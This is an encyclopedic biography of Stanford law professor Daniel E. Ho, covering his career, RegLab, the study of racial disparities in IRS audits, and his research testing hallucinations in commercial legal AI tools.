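# Daniel E. Ho: legal scholar, political scientist and founding director of Stanford's RegLab

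## Education, Stanford career and honors

Daniel E. Ho is a legal scholar and political scientist at Stanford University, where he holds an endowed chair in law and directs the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which builds and tests data tools with government agencies. His main field is administrative law, which governs what government agencies may do and how they must make decisions. He uses the methods of empirical legal studies, testing claims about law with data and statistics. Much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence, which agencies use and may have to regulate.

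In April 2026, Ho accepted the CodeX Prize, a Stanford award for work on law and computing. In his *Stanford Codex 2026 Award Remarks*, Ho (2026) said he felt "somewhat like an interloper" because he had never set out to do computational law. He was driven by how government treats ordinary people who file for a tax refund, an unemployment check, asylum or veterans' benefits. He said these filings make up the vast majority of dealings between citizens and the state, and that government loses public trust when it gets them wrong. Other scholars had documented the failures at length, and Ho turned to technology because he wanted to design repairs and test them in the field.

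Ho cited Michigan, where officials turned legal obligations into software so badly that the state falsely accused some 40,000 residents of fraud, with an error rate of 93 percent. He also described how one of his researchers, while building an AI aid for a federal benefits-type program worth billions of dollars, noticed a button with the wrong text. The agency's contractors replied that they would have to check whether their work order covered a correction, and that it might take around six weeks. Ho estimated that a Stanford undergraduate could do it in five minutes. He attributed the delay to procurement rules, a shortage of technical staff and old computer systems, problems that better software would not fix.

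Ho is a little modest in calling himself an "interloper", since he had helped write a widely usable piece of statistical software before he finished law school. But that software was for working out causes and effects, which broadly fits his account of coming to AI as someone who wanted to know whether a given policy works.

### Training in political science and law

Ho earned a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2000, with highest honors and as valedictorian of his department. He earned a PhD in government, Harvard's name for political science, in 2004 and a law degree from Yale in 2005. His CV from about 2019 gives the title of his dissertation as *Causal Inference in Political Science and Law*. Causal inference is the part of statistics that tries to separate the effect of a cause from what would have happened anyway. Gary King, a Harvard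 political scientist known for his work on research methods, chaired the dissertation committee. Its other members were Jim Alt, Ian Ayres and Kevin Quinn, who later became one of Ho's most frequent co-authors.

At Yale, Ho edited the *Yale Law Journal* and won the prize for the best paper by a third-year student. The law professor Richard Sander had argued that affirmative action harms Black law students by placing them in schools where they struggle. Ho responded in the journal in 2005 with "Why Affirmative Action Does Not Cause Black Students to Fail the Bar", and followed it with a further reply to Sander.

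Ho clerked for Judge Stephen F. Williams on the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit from 2005 to 2006. That court hears a large share of the challenges to federal agencies' rules and decisions, so its opinions shape administrative law more than those of any other appeals court. Expertise Finder's *Daniel E. Ho, Stanford University* also lists a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science. Ho's CV does not, and the fellowship's dates are unclear.

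### Posts at Stanford and elsewhere

Ho joined Stanford Law School as an assistant professor in 2006 and was a full professor four years later. The table lists his academic posts as of late 2026. A title "by courtesy" is a secondary appointment in a department other than the professor's own.

| Post | Years |
|---|---|
| **Current** | |
| William Benjamin Scott and Luna M. Scott Professor of Law | since 2015 |
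| Senior fellow, Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) | since 2016 |
| Professor of political science | by courtesy from 2017, in full from 2019 |
| Director, RegLab | since 2018 |
| Professor of computer science, by courtesy | by April 2024 |
| Senior fellow, Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) | since November 2023 |
| Associate director, HAI | 2019 to 2023, and again by 2026 |
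| Faculty fellow, Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences | 2017 to 2025, and 2026–27 |
| **Past** | |
| Assistant professor of law | 2006 to 2009 |
| Associate professor of law | 2009 to 2010 |
| Professor of law, before the Scott chair | 2010 to 2015 |
| Visiting professor, New York University School of Law | fall 2011 |
| Visiting professor, Yale Law School | spring 2012 |
| Visiting scholar, University of Chicago | spring 2016 |
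| Fellow, Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences | 2025–26 |

The dates before 2019 come from Ho's CV, and the later ones from other records. Stanford Law School (2024) listed the computer science post that April, and the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences gives his years there in its profile, *Daniel Ho*. For political science, the CV lists only the 2017 courtesy appointment. Justia's directory entry, *Daniel E. Ho*, shows that appointment ending in 2019 and lists him as professor of political science afterwards. Stanford's announcements also drop "by courtesy" from December 2019 on.

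Sources differ on Ho's current position at HAI. Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019) announced his appointment that December, with responsibility for connecting the institute with local, national and foreign governments. In November 2023 Stanford HAI (2023) thanked him as an outgoing associate director and moved him to senior fellow. Yet Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* lists him in late November 2026 as a current associate director. He seems to have returned to the post between June 2025, when the institute's news pages still called him a senior fellow, and July 2026, when an item on his Stanford HAI profile, *Daniel E. Ho*, called him associate director. Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho* still gives only the senior fellowship. He probably holds both titles, as several of his colleagues at the institute do.

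Ho was president of the Society for Empirical Legal Studies in 2011–12 and co-edited the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* from 2013 to 2016. In January 2015 he taught an introductory statistics session to more than 100 federal judges from the western states. By 2019 his Stanford courses included administrative law, statistical inference and a practicum called "Administering by Algorithm", an early sign of where his research was heading. He has also held several government advisory posts, including a seat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC).

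### Comparing like with like

Two early projects show how Ho approaches research questions. One is purely methodological. Researchers have no experiment to draw on for most questions about law. For example, nobody assigns lawyers to injured people at random, so a researcher compares people who had a lawyer with people who did not, and uses a statistical model to adjust for other differences between them.

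Ho wrote *Matching as Nonparametric Preprocessing for Reducing Model Dependence in Parametric Causal Inference* (2007) with his former supervisor, King; Kosuke Imai, then a political scientist at Princeton; and Elizabeth Stuart, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins. They began by pointing out that, in studies of cause and effect, researchers usually choose the estimates they publish from many trial runs that readers never see. Those estimates can vary widely with the choice of control variables or the shape of the curve, so readers can't know whether the published figure is typical or just the one that suited the researcher's theory.

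Suppose 40 injured people claim compensation without a lawyer, ten at each of four levels of severity. Another ten, all badly hurt, claim with a lawyer.

| Severity of injury | Average award without a lawyer | Average award with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | no cases |
| 3 | $6,000 | no cases |
| 5 | $18,000 | no cases |
| 7 | $38,000 | $42,000 |

The 40 people without a lawyer got $16,000 on average, $26,000 less than the people with one. That comparison is unfair because the people with lawyers had worse injuries. If a researcher assumes that awards rise with severity in a straight line, the best-fitting line through the cases without a lawyer predicts $34,000 at severity 7, which makes the lawyer worth $8,000. A second researcher, using the same data, fits a curve that passes through all four averages and predicts $38,000, which halves the lawyer's estimated value to $4,000.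 Someone who hopes to show that lawyers matter could report the $8,000 and never mention the curve.

Matching addresses this before the researcher fits any model. The researcher sets aside the 30 people with milder injuries, who have no counterpart in the other group, and compares the ten badly hurt people in each group. The difference is $4,000 whether the researcher then fits a line or a curve, because every remaining case has the same severity.

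Few people match exactly, so some differences remain after matching. Ho and his colleagues therefore advised researchers to match first and then apply whatever model they would have used anyway. With only small differences left to correct, the choice of model matters much less. They offered free matching software called MatchIt, which Ho dates to 2004. Part of the appeal of matching is that researchers can settle the matches before looking at any outcomes, which makes it harder to keep adjusting the analysis until it gives the answer they want.

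The method is seriously limited, though, because it can balance only what somebody recorded. If lawyers pick clients with stronger evidence, and nobody measured the evidence, then the $4,000 is too high and matching on severity won't fix it. The estimate also covers only the badly hurt, because the example has no information on what a lawyer would do for someone with a sprained wrist.

Random assignment avoids the first problem because it balances unmeasured factors as well as measured ones. Ho looked for cases where government had already randomized something. California, for example, orders the names on its ballots by a randomly drawn alphabet, and he and Imai used the draws from 1978 to 2002 to estimate how much a candidate's ballot position affects the vote. In Seattle, Ho carried out the random assignment himself.

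### The food inspectors of King County

Becky Elias managed the food program at the public health department for Seattle and King County, Washington. She told *Stanford Lawyer*, the law school's magazine, that when she joined, the county was looking into restaurant grading, with window signs summarizing inspection results. Ho had already published a long article on such schemes in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2012. A grade is of little use to diners if it depends on which inspector visits.

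Agencies leave many decisions, such as how to grade a kitchen inspection or whether to grant asylum, to front-line staff who work alone and use their own judgment. A school of thought called "democratic experimentalism" holds that peer review, in which colleagues look directly at each other's work and discuss it, can keep such decisions accurate and consistent. The idea had been widely influential, but Ho noted in *Does Peer Review Work?* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2017) that there was little systematic evidence for it.

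Ho and Elias led the test, which began in 2014, and described it in *Government Under Review* (2016). They randomly assigned half of the county's food inspection staff to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections and scored health code violations independently, so the researchers had two sets of scores for the same kitchen at the same time. The team then used the paired scores to find the violations that caused the most confusion, and trained the inspectors on those.

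Inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed nearly 60 percent of the time. Critics of bureaucracy often suspect that outcomes depend on which official a person happens to get, and the paired scores measured this directly in a routine job with a written code.

Peer review also led inspectors to cite more violations. The increase came from those who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the staff became more consistent as its lenient members grew stricter. Agreement could easily have risen instead because strict inspectors relaxed to keep the peace with their colleagues, which would have left diners somewhat less protected.

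The result still concerns only citations and consistency. Two inspectors can agree and both be wrong, and the study did not show that cases of food poisoning fell. It also combined the paired visits with the training that grew out of them, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The study covered one department over four months.

A later trial gives some reason for caution in generalizing the finding. In *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, Ho and Ouellette (2020) tested a form of peer review on patent applications at the US Patent and Trademark Office. With peer review, examiners searched harder, cited more scientific literature, and were less likely to grant an application at the first decision. But the effects were substantially weaker, and the costs substantially higher, than earlier writing on the subject had led people to expect. The two results are compatible,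 because bringing outside scientists into a patent file takes much more work than sending two inspectors out in one car. Peer review probably works best where the peers are already employed by the agency and can see the same facts.

### Honors

The matching paper won Ho the 2007–08 Warren Miller Prize for the best article in the journal *Political Analysis*. In 2010 he received Stanford Law School's John Bingham Hurlbut Award for Excellence in Teaching.

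Most of his later research prizes come from computer science or from areas where it overlaps with law. In June 2023 a leading conference on algorithmic fairness gave a best-paper award to "The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff", a study of how limits on data collection affect the US government's ability to check its programs for racial disparities. According to Stanford Law School's *Daniel Ho Receives AI Awards and Appointments Including AAAS* (2024), he shared the award with Arushi Gupta, Victor Wu, Helen Webley Brown and Jennifer King. He won a second best-paper award that August for work on federal AI policy.

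Ho's law school profile also lists the SafeBench First Prize in AI Safety, without a year or the name of the winning paper. SafeBench was a competition for new tests of AI risk, run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Cybench, which Ho co-wrote with a large Stanford team, is the most likely winner. It uses hacking exercises to measure how well language models can carry out cyberattacks.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society and research center founded in 1780, elected Ho in April 2024 as one of 250 new members. Its page *Daniel E. Ho* lists his specialty as law.

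Ho received two prizes from Stanford in March and April 2026. The first, on March 3, was the Miriam Aaron Roland Volunteer Service Prize, for faculty who combine research and teaching with public service. Christopher Manning, a prominent researcher in language and AI, wrote in the nomination letter that "very few people in academia" manage to do rigorous research and also build systems that practitioners outside academia use, according to Stanford University's *Awards recognize collaboration and public service* (2026).

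The CodeX Prize followed on April 16. It rewards a contribution that has had a lasting effect on legal informatics, the study of information technology in law. Stanford Law School's *Stanford's FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026) singled out three papers: "Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State" and "Government by Algorithm", which deal with how agencies use AI, and "Large Legal Fictions", which measures how often language models get the law wrong. Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist who co-founded CodeX, said Ho "has helped define a field".

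## RegLab and its study of race in tax audits

Ho's Seattle experiment needed an agency willing to let an outsider test its staff. Many such projects never start because the contract costs too much, the agency can't share its data, or nobody there has the technical skill to use the results. Ho founded RegLab to reduce those obstacles, according to *Daniel E. Ho receives Roland Prize for public service*, which Stanford's public service center, the Haas Center, published in March 2026. Stanford, which has no school of public policy, was considering other ways to contribute. Ho told the center that the biggest advances in AI were happening "at a distance from the programs that shape people's lives most".

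The Haas Center dates RegLab's launch to around 2020, but Ho's CV from about 2019 lists him as the lab's director from 2018, so 2018 is the better date. The later date may refer to a public launch or may be imprecise.

RegLab chooses projects by their benefit to the public, the agency's readiness, and their fit with the lab's expertise in regulation and machine learning. Undergraduates, recent graduates on research fellowships, postdoctoral researchers, professors and permanent staff do the work, and some projects begin as class assignments. The lab says philanthropy pays for it. One backer is Stanford Impact Labs, a university program that funds research partnerships. This funding probably eases the contracting problem too, since an agency can accept free help with much less paperwork than it needs to hire a vendor.

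Preeti Hehmeyer became RegLab's executive director on March 2, 2026, and runs its daily operations and strategy. She previously managed research partnerships with state and local governments at SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab Names Preeti Hehmeyer as Executive Director*.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, RegLab built tools and procedures for Santa Clara County's public health department. Stanford Impact Labs' *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab)* describes two further partnerships. RegLab is working with federal and state environmental protection agencies to develop ways to detect water pollution, including from satellite images. It is also prototyping improvements to unemployment insurance with the US Department of Labor. The share of unemployment insurance payments made on time fell from over 90 percent to just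 above 50 percent when the pandemic hit.

### Estimating race from names and places

RegLab's tax research has probably had a more visible effect on a federal agency than any of its other work. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits only about one individual return in 200, but it has long given special attention to people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The EITC supports low- and middle-income workers and pays them the difference in cash if the credit exceeds the tax they owe. About 31 million households receive it. The IRS conducts nearly all its audits of EITC claimants by mail, and about two-thirds of them before it pays the refund. Claimants who don't answer the letter usually lose the money.

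Researchers already suspected a racial gap in audits. In 2019 the tax researcher K. M. Bloomquist noted that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black. But the IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, and tax returns are confidential. Ho's team originally wanted to improve audits with machine learning and to know whether the existing process was biased, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. On his first day in office in 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess how their programs affected racial equity. Treasury economists then joined the project and gave the team access to data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014.

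*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents the study. Hadi Elzayn was a researcher at RegLab, and Ho supervised the project with Jacob Goldin, a tax law professor at the University of Chicago. The team circulated a first version in January 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final one.

They began by estimating the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighborhood. For each taxpayer they multiplied four numbers:

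P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighborhood | Black)

"P(surname | Black)" means the share of Black people who have that surname. The researchers calculated the same product for non-Black people, then divided the first product by the total of the two. The first-name data came from mortgage applications, and the data on surnames and the racial makeup of neighborhoods of roughly 600 to 3,000 people came from the census. The average estimated probability of being Black was 12.2 percent, the same as the Black share of the US population. But only 4.4 percent of taxpayers had a probability of 90 percent or more, so the method could identify few people as Black with confidence.

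The team therefore needed to know how much these guesses might distort the gap in audit rates. They calculated the gap in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other likely to overstate it. A hypothetical example shows why. A town has 1,000 taxpayers on the north side, 80 percent of them Black, and 1,000 on the south side, 20 percent of them Black.

| Invented town | Audits of Black taxpayers | Audits of others | All audits |
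|---|---|---|---|
| North side | 32 of 800 | 4 of 200 | 36 of 1,000 |
| South side | 6 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 14 of 1,000 |

The true audit rates are 3.8 percent for Black taxpayers and 1.2 percent for others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. A researcher who sees only the last column and each side's racial makeup has to estimate that gap.

The first method divides each audit between the two groups according to the probability that the taxpayer is Black. It counts 80 percent of the north side's 36 audits as audits of Black taxpayers and 20 percent as audits of others, and does the reverse on the south side. That gives audit rates of about 3.2 percent for Black taxpayers and 1.8 percent for others, a gap of 1.3 points. The estimate is too low because Black residents are audited more than their non-Black neighbors, and the method assigns some of their audits to those neighbors.

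The second method fits a straight line. The north side's Black share is 60 percentage points higher and its audit rate is 2.2 points higher, so on that line, going from no Black residents to all Black residents would raise the audit rate by 2.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.7 points. This is too high as an estimate of the racial gap, because northerners of either race face more audits than southerners of the same race, and the estimate includes that difference.

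The true value is between the two estimates if both patterns hold. Elzayn and colleagues checked this with North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. They matched about 2.5 million voters to tax returns and found that both patterns held for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants.

The team's lower estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers nationwide and 0.43 percent of others, a ratio of 2.9. The higher estimate gave a ratio of 4.7. The team found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

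### What the IRS was looking for

Most of the gap, 70 to 73 percent, came from differences in audit rates among EITC claimants. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits EITC claimants more.

Those shares depend on how the gap is divided, and other reasonable methods put the part arising among claimants at 32 to 83 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023) summarizes a follow-up analysis by Thomas Hertz, an IRS economist and co-author of the study, and government colleagues. They found preliminarily that auditing claimants and non-claimants at the same rate would narrow the racial gap as much as auditing Black and other claimants at the same rate. The IRS could therefore narrow the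 gap by auditing fewer EITC claims, without changing how it selects them.

Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause among EITC claimants, because software picks most of these audits and has no information on race. Elzayn and colleagues examined what the software was designed to find. They used nearly 72,000 audits from an IRS research program that picks taxpayers at random and checks almost every line of their returns. Because these audits show what people owed, the team could treat the EITC claimants among them as a small population and simulate different rules for choosing the 1.45 percent to audit. The table gives the lower of the two estimates of the gap for each rule.

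| Rule for choosing EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The gap reverses if the IRS targets the largest underpayments, whatever their source. It returns if the IRS looks only for credits that people should not have claimed. The last row is close to what the IRS actually did.

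The two rules find different mistakes. Overclaimed credits usually involve children. To claim the EITC for a child, a parent must live with that child for more than half the year, and someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child. Ho and his colleagues estimated that about 27 percent of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16 percent of other claimants, and suggested that lower marriage rates were part of the reason.

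The largest underpayments mostly come from people who run a business and hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the EITC. These people are disproportionately non-Black. The EITC was also capped at $6,143 in 2014, while there is no limit on how much income a person can hide.

In the January 2023 version of the study, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) argued that the gap also grows when the IRS tries to minimize its "no-change rate", the share of audits that turn up nothing. An agency that does this picks the returns most likely to contain an error, even a small one. In an invented example, the IRS can afford 100 audits and has two groups of 100 returns to choose from.

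| Invented example | Claims for a child | Business owners |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 80% | 40% |
| Underpayment if there is an error | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Part of that from overclaimed credits | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected underpayment per audit | $2,400 | $8,000 |
| Expected overclaimed credits per audit | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| Black taxpayers in the group | 40 | 15 |

If the IRS selects taxpayers by the chance of an error, it audits the first group, which includes 40 Black taxpayers, and finds 80 errors worth $240,000. If it selects them by predicted dollars, it audits the business owners, who include 15 Black taxpayers, and finds only 40 errors, but these are worth $800,000. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), which Ho co-wrote, had found a similar effect for income. Predicting dollars instead of the chance of an error moved audits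 toward richer people and raised more revenue.

But the final version of the study no longer gives this as an explanation for the racial gap. In the example, an IRS that looks only for overclaimed credits audits the first group whether it selects returns by the likelihood of an error or by the dollar amount. When the researchers simulated that goal with tax data, selecting by likelihood even produced a somewhat smaller gap than selecting by dollar amount. The popular summary of the study, that the IRS should go after big errors instead of likely ones, is therefore only partly right, because the decision to focus on credits matters most.

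The focus on credits explains only part of the gap. Among claimants, the gap was nearly 2 points, but it would be about 1.1 if the IRS could identify the worst overclaims perfectly. Faulty predictions probably account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether an adult is related to a child, and the father's name was missing for 54 percent of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37 percent for others. That makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that a Black father's claim is valid. Fixing such errors might narrow the gap even if the IRS kept its focus on credits.

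Switching to audits that target the largest underpayments would cost the IRS more. It spent about $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and $23 to audit any other EITC return. The team estimated that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might still have to do fewer audits in the short run because it has a limited number of examiners with the right skills.

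### Limits of estimated race

The name-and-place method assumes that, among people of the same race, name and location are unrelated. The statisticians Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman have questioned this, because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the assumption is probably false, but say that estimates using location alone, which don't need it, gave much the same result. So did estimates that left out the 27 percent of taxpayers with a missing name or address.

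Voters in North Carolina may also differ from taxpayers elsewhere, but the team found similar patterns in six other states. Separately, government economists confirmed a gap in a national sample of people living in certain subsidized apartments.

The evidence is weaker for people who don't claim the EITC. In North Carolina, the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the higher estimate, so that estimate isn't a reliable upper limit. The study also compares Black taxpayers with everyone else and counts Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black, so it can't show whether the IRS audits those groups unusually often. The simulations only approximate the IRS's software, and the agency doesn't allow researchers to publish that software's details. It is well established that a large gap exists, but its exact size and causes are less certain.

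The IRS could avoid most of these problems by recording race. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined why federal agencies so often don't. For nearly 50 years the government has practiced "data minimization", which means collecting and keeping only the information an agency needs for its task. This protects privacy, but it can leave an agency unable to tell whether its programs treat racial groups differently. Biden's order had required agencies to find out, but many lacked the data. Ho and his co-authors recommended amending the Privacy Act of 1974, simplifying the approval of new data collection and adding safeguards against misuse. According to Stanford Law School, the paper won a prize from the Future of Privacy Forum in January 2024, besides its best-paper award, so privacy specialists seem to have taken the argument seriously.

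The tax study is partly a counterexample, since Ho and his colleagues measured a disparity without anyone asking taxpayers their race. But they needed 148 million returns, a Treasury partnership and a new statistical method, which few agencies could manage routinely. Even then, they could only estimate that Black taxpayers were audited at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers.

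### The IRS's response

IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported the study. He also stressed the "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate of audit rates by race. That September, the IRS (2023) told Wyden that internal work had validated the study's general findings. It promised to sharply reduce mail audits of the EITC and similar credits in fiscal 2024. It said it had already changed how its software used information about where children live, and would test two new ways of choosing returns and publish the results.

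The study was probably an important cause of the changes to audits, but not the only one. A 2022 Treasury order had also barred the IRS from using new funding to raise audit rates on households earning under $400,000, which gave it another reason to avoid auditing EITC claimants. RegLab and its funder credit the study with an "overhaul" of audits, but Werfel used that word for tax enforcement in general.

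The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified a further problem in its 2024 report *Tax Enforcement*. When a taxpayer doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS cancels the credit and counts the audit as having found an error. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it may keep targeting people who don't answer their mail, whether or not they broke the rules. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed every one as open in July 2026, with no update from the IRS since January 2025.

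The IRS cut EITC audits significantly in fiscal 2024, as its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), confirmed in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS also introduced a new scoring model. In one of the two pilots, which began in August 2024, it is directly testing the Stanford finding by auditing the business expenses of people who claim the EITC or similar credits. These audits are done by mail, which could avoid much of the extra cost. But TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to set one and to check the demographics of its audits every year.

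Preliminary results from the business-expense pilot were due in June 2025, and results from the other pilot were due about a year after its planned start in fiscal 2025. Neither appears to be public as of late 2026, so it isn't clear whether the gap has narrowed.

Williamson and Chen (2026) report in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* that the agency lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and they argue that its ability to enforce the tax code has declined. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Business audits need skilled examiners, so the reform that Ho's team favored is now harder to carry out.

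In *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, Hood (2026) reported in September that audits still fell overwhelmingly on those two groups. Pressure to check credits is also growing. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reported that the share of refundable credit payments that the IRS should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. An agency short of examiners could respond by sending more of the cheap audit letters that produced much of the racial gap.

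## Testing legal AI and building tools for law reform

Ho could measure the racial gap in tax audits because the Treasury shared its data, but the companies that sell AI to lawyers were less open. By early 2024 they were marketing research tools built on large language models (AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt) and claiming that these tools avoided "hallucination", or making things up. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but none of the companies had published clear evidence for their claims.

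*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), posted that May, tested the claims. Ho wrote it with Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani, Mirac Suzgun and Christopher Manning of Stanford and Matthew Dahl of Yale. Ho, Dahl, Magesh and Suzgun had already written "Large Legal Fictions", which found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58 to 82 percent of legal questions and was later cited for Ho's CodeX Prize. The new paper tested whether specialist tools did better.

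### Why a tool with a law library still gets things wrong

The commercial tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a lawyer types a question, the system searches a legal database for relevant documents. It then passes the question and the documents to a language model, which writes the answer. If the lawyer asks when a court decided an obscure case, the model can take the year from the retrieved text instead of guessing from its training data.

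The search can fail, though. It usually looks for text that resembles the question, so it can return a passage that matches the words but comes from the wrong state, or from a case that a later court overruled. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. The model can also misread good documents. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court ruling on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska court had not cited the ruling.

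Companies used "hallucination" in different ways, sometimes only for invented cases. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's promise could be true only in the narrow sense that its links open real documents. The researchers pointed out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be hallucination-free. They also thought a real but irrelevant case could be more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer has to read it to notice the problem.

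### The test and its results

The team assembled 202 questions. Eighty covered general legal research, including old bar exam questions, and 70 had answers that varied by jurisdiction or had changed over time. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before testing so they couldn't drop the ones that the tools got right. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed 85 percent of the time.

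| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, which the team tested without a legal database. But Ask Practical Law AI, made by Westlaw's parent company, Thomson Reuters, had a low rate because it seldom gave a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers (refusals and answers without a supporting source), its hallucination rate was about 46 percent, compared with 44 percent for Westlaw and 21 percent for Lexis+ AI.

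Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes. The legal technology site LawNext highlighted this explanation in *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), but length probably accounts for only about half of the gap in hallucination rates. If every word carried the same risk, Lexis+ AI would hallucinate about 26 percent of the time at Westlaw's length, still well below Westlaw's 33 percent. Reasoning seems to have mattered too, since the researchers found reasoning errors in 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28 percent of those from Lexis+ AI.

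### The vendors' objections

The first version of the paper had no results for Westlaw's main AI tool. It covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on how-to guides and templates instead of court decisions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported complaints that this product wasn't comparable to Lexis+ AI. The paper had also challenged a Thomson Reuters executive's statement that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he was talking about the Westlaw tool, which the team hadn't tested. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at a law firm, asked that tool one of the questions the paper had highlighted, why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, and it correctly replied that she hadn't.

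Ho told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, which he said showed how badly the field lacked transparency. Thomson Reuters said in *AI on Trial* that it had provided access in the days before publication, after the researchers offered it an early look at the paper. The original testing had ended by then.

The critics had a point, since the paper disclosed the substitution but still drew conclusions about legal research tools from a product built for something else. Thomson Reuters had called its Westlaw product "the right tool for this work" in a statement to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). But in the late May retest, that product hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, though it also gave twice as many accurate answers.

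LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that Ho had not contacted it, that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. After the retest, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, wrote that the tool was about 90 percent accurate in the company's own tests, which used the kinds of questions customers ask. He suspected the Stanford test included types of questions the company rarely or never saw.

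Magesh and colleagues accepted that their rates did not estimate how often the tools erred in everyday use. They had chosen hard questions to test whether RAG had solved the problem of hallucination, as the marketing implied. Dahn's explanation is also only partial, because the tools often hallucinated on general research questions, including those from the bar exam. They were most accurate on questions with false premises, which look most like trick questions.

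### What later tests found

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) reported the same accuracy figures when the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the paper, but the products have since changed, so these rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advised readers to treat the study with caution. It also noted an April 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool.

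The most encouraging later result comes from *VLAIR* (2025), a study by Vals AI, which evaluates AI products. *VLAIR* tested three specialist tools and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms. The four products were 78 to 81 percent accurate, and all scored higher overall than lawyers working without generative AI. The published results didn't include Westlaw or Lexis+ AI, and vendors could withdraw before publication, so the products that remained may be better than average.

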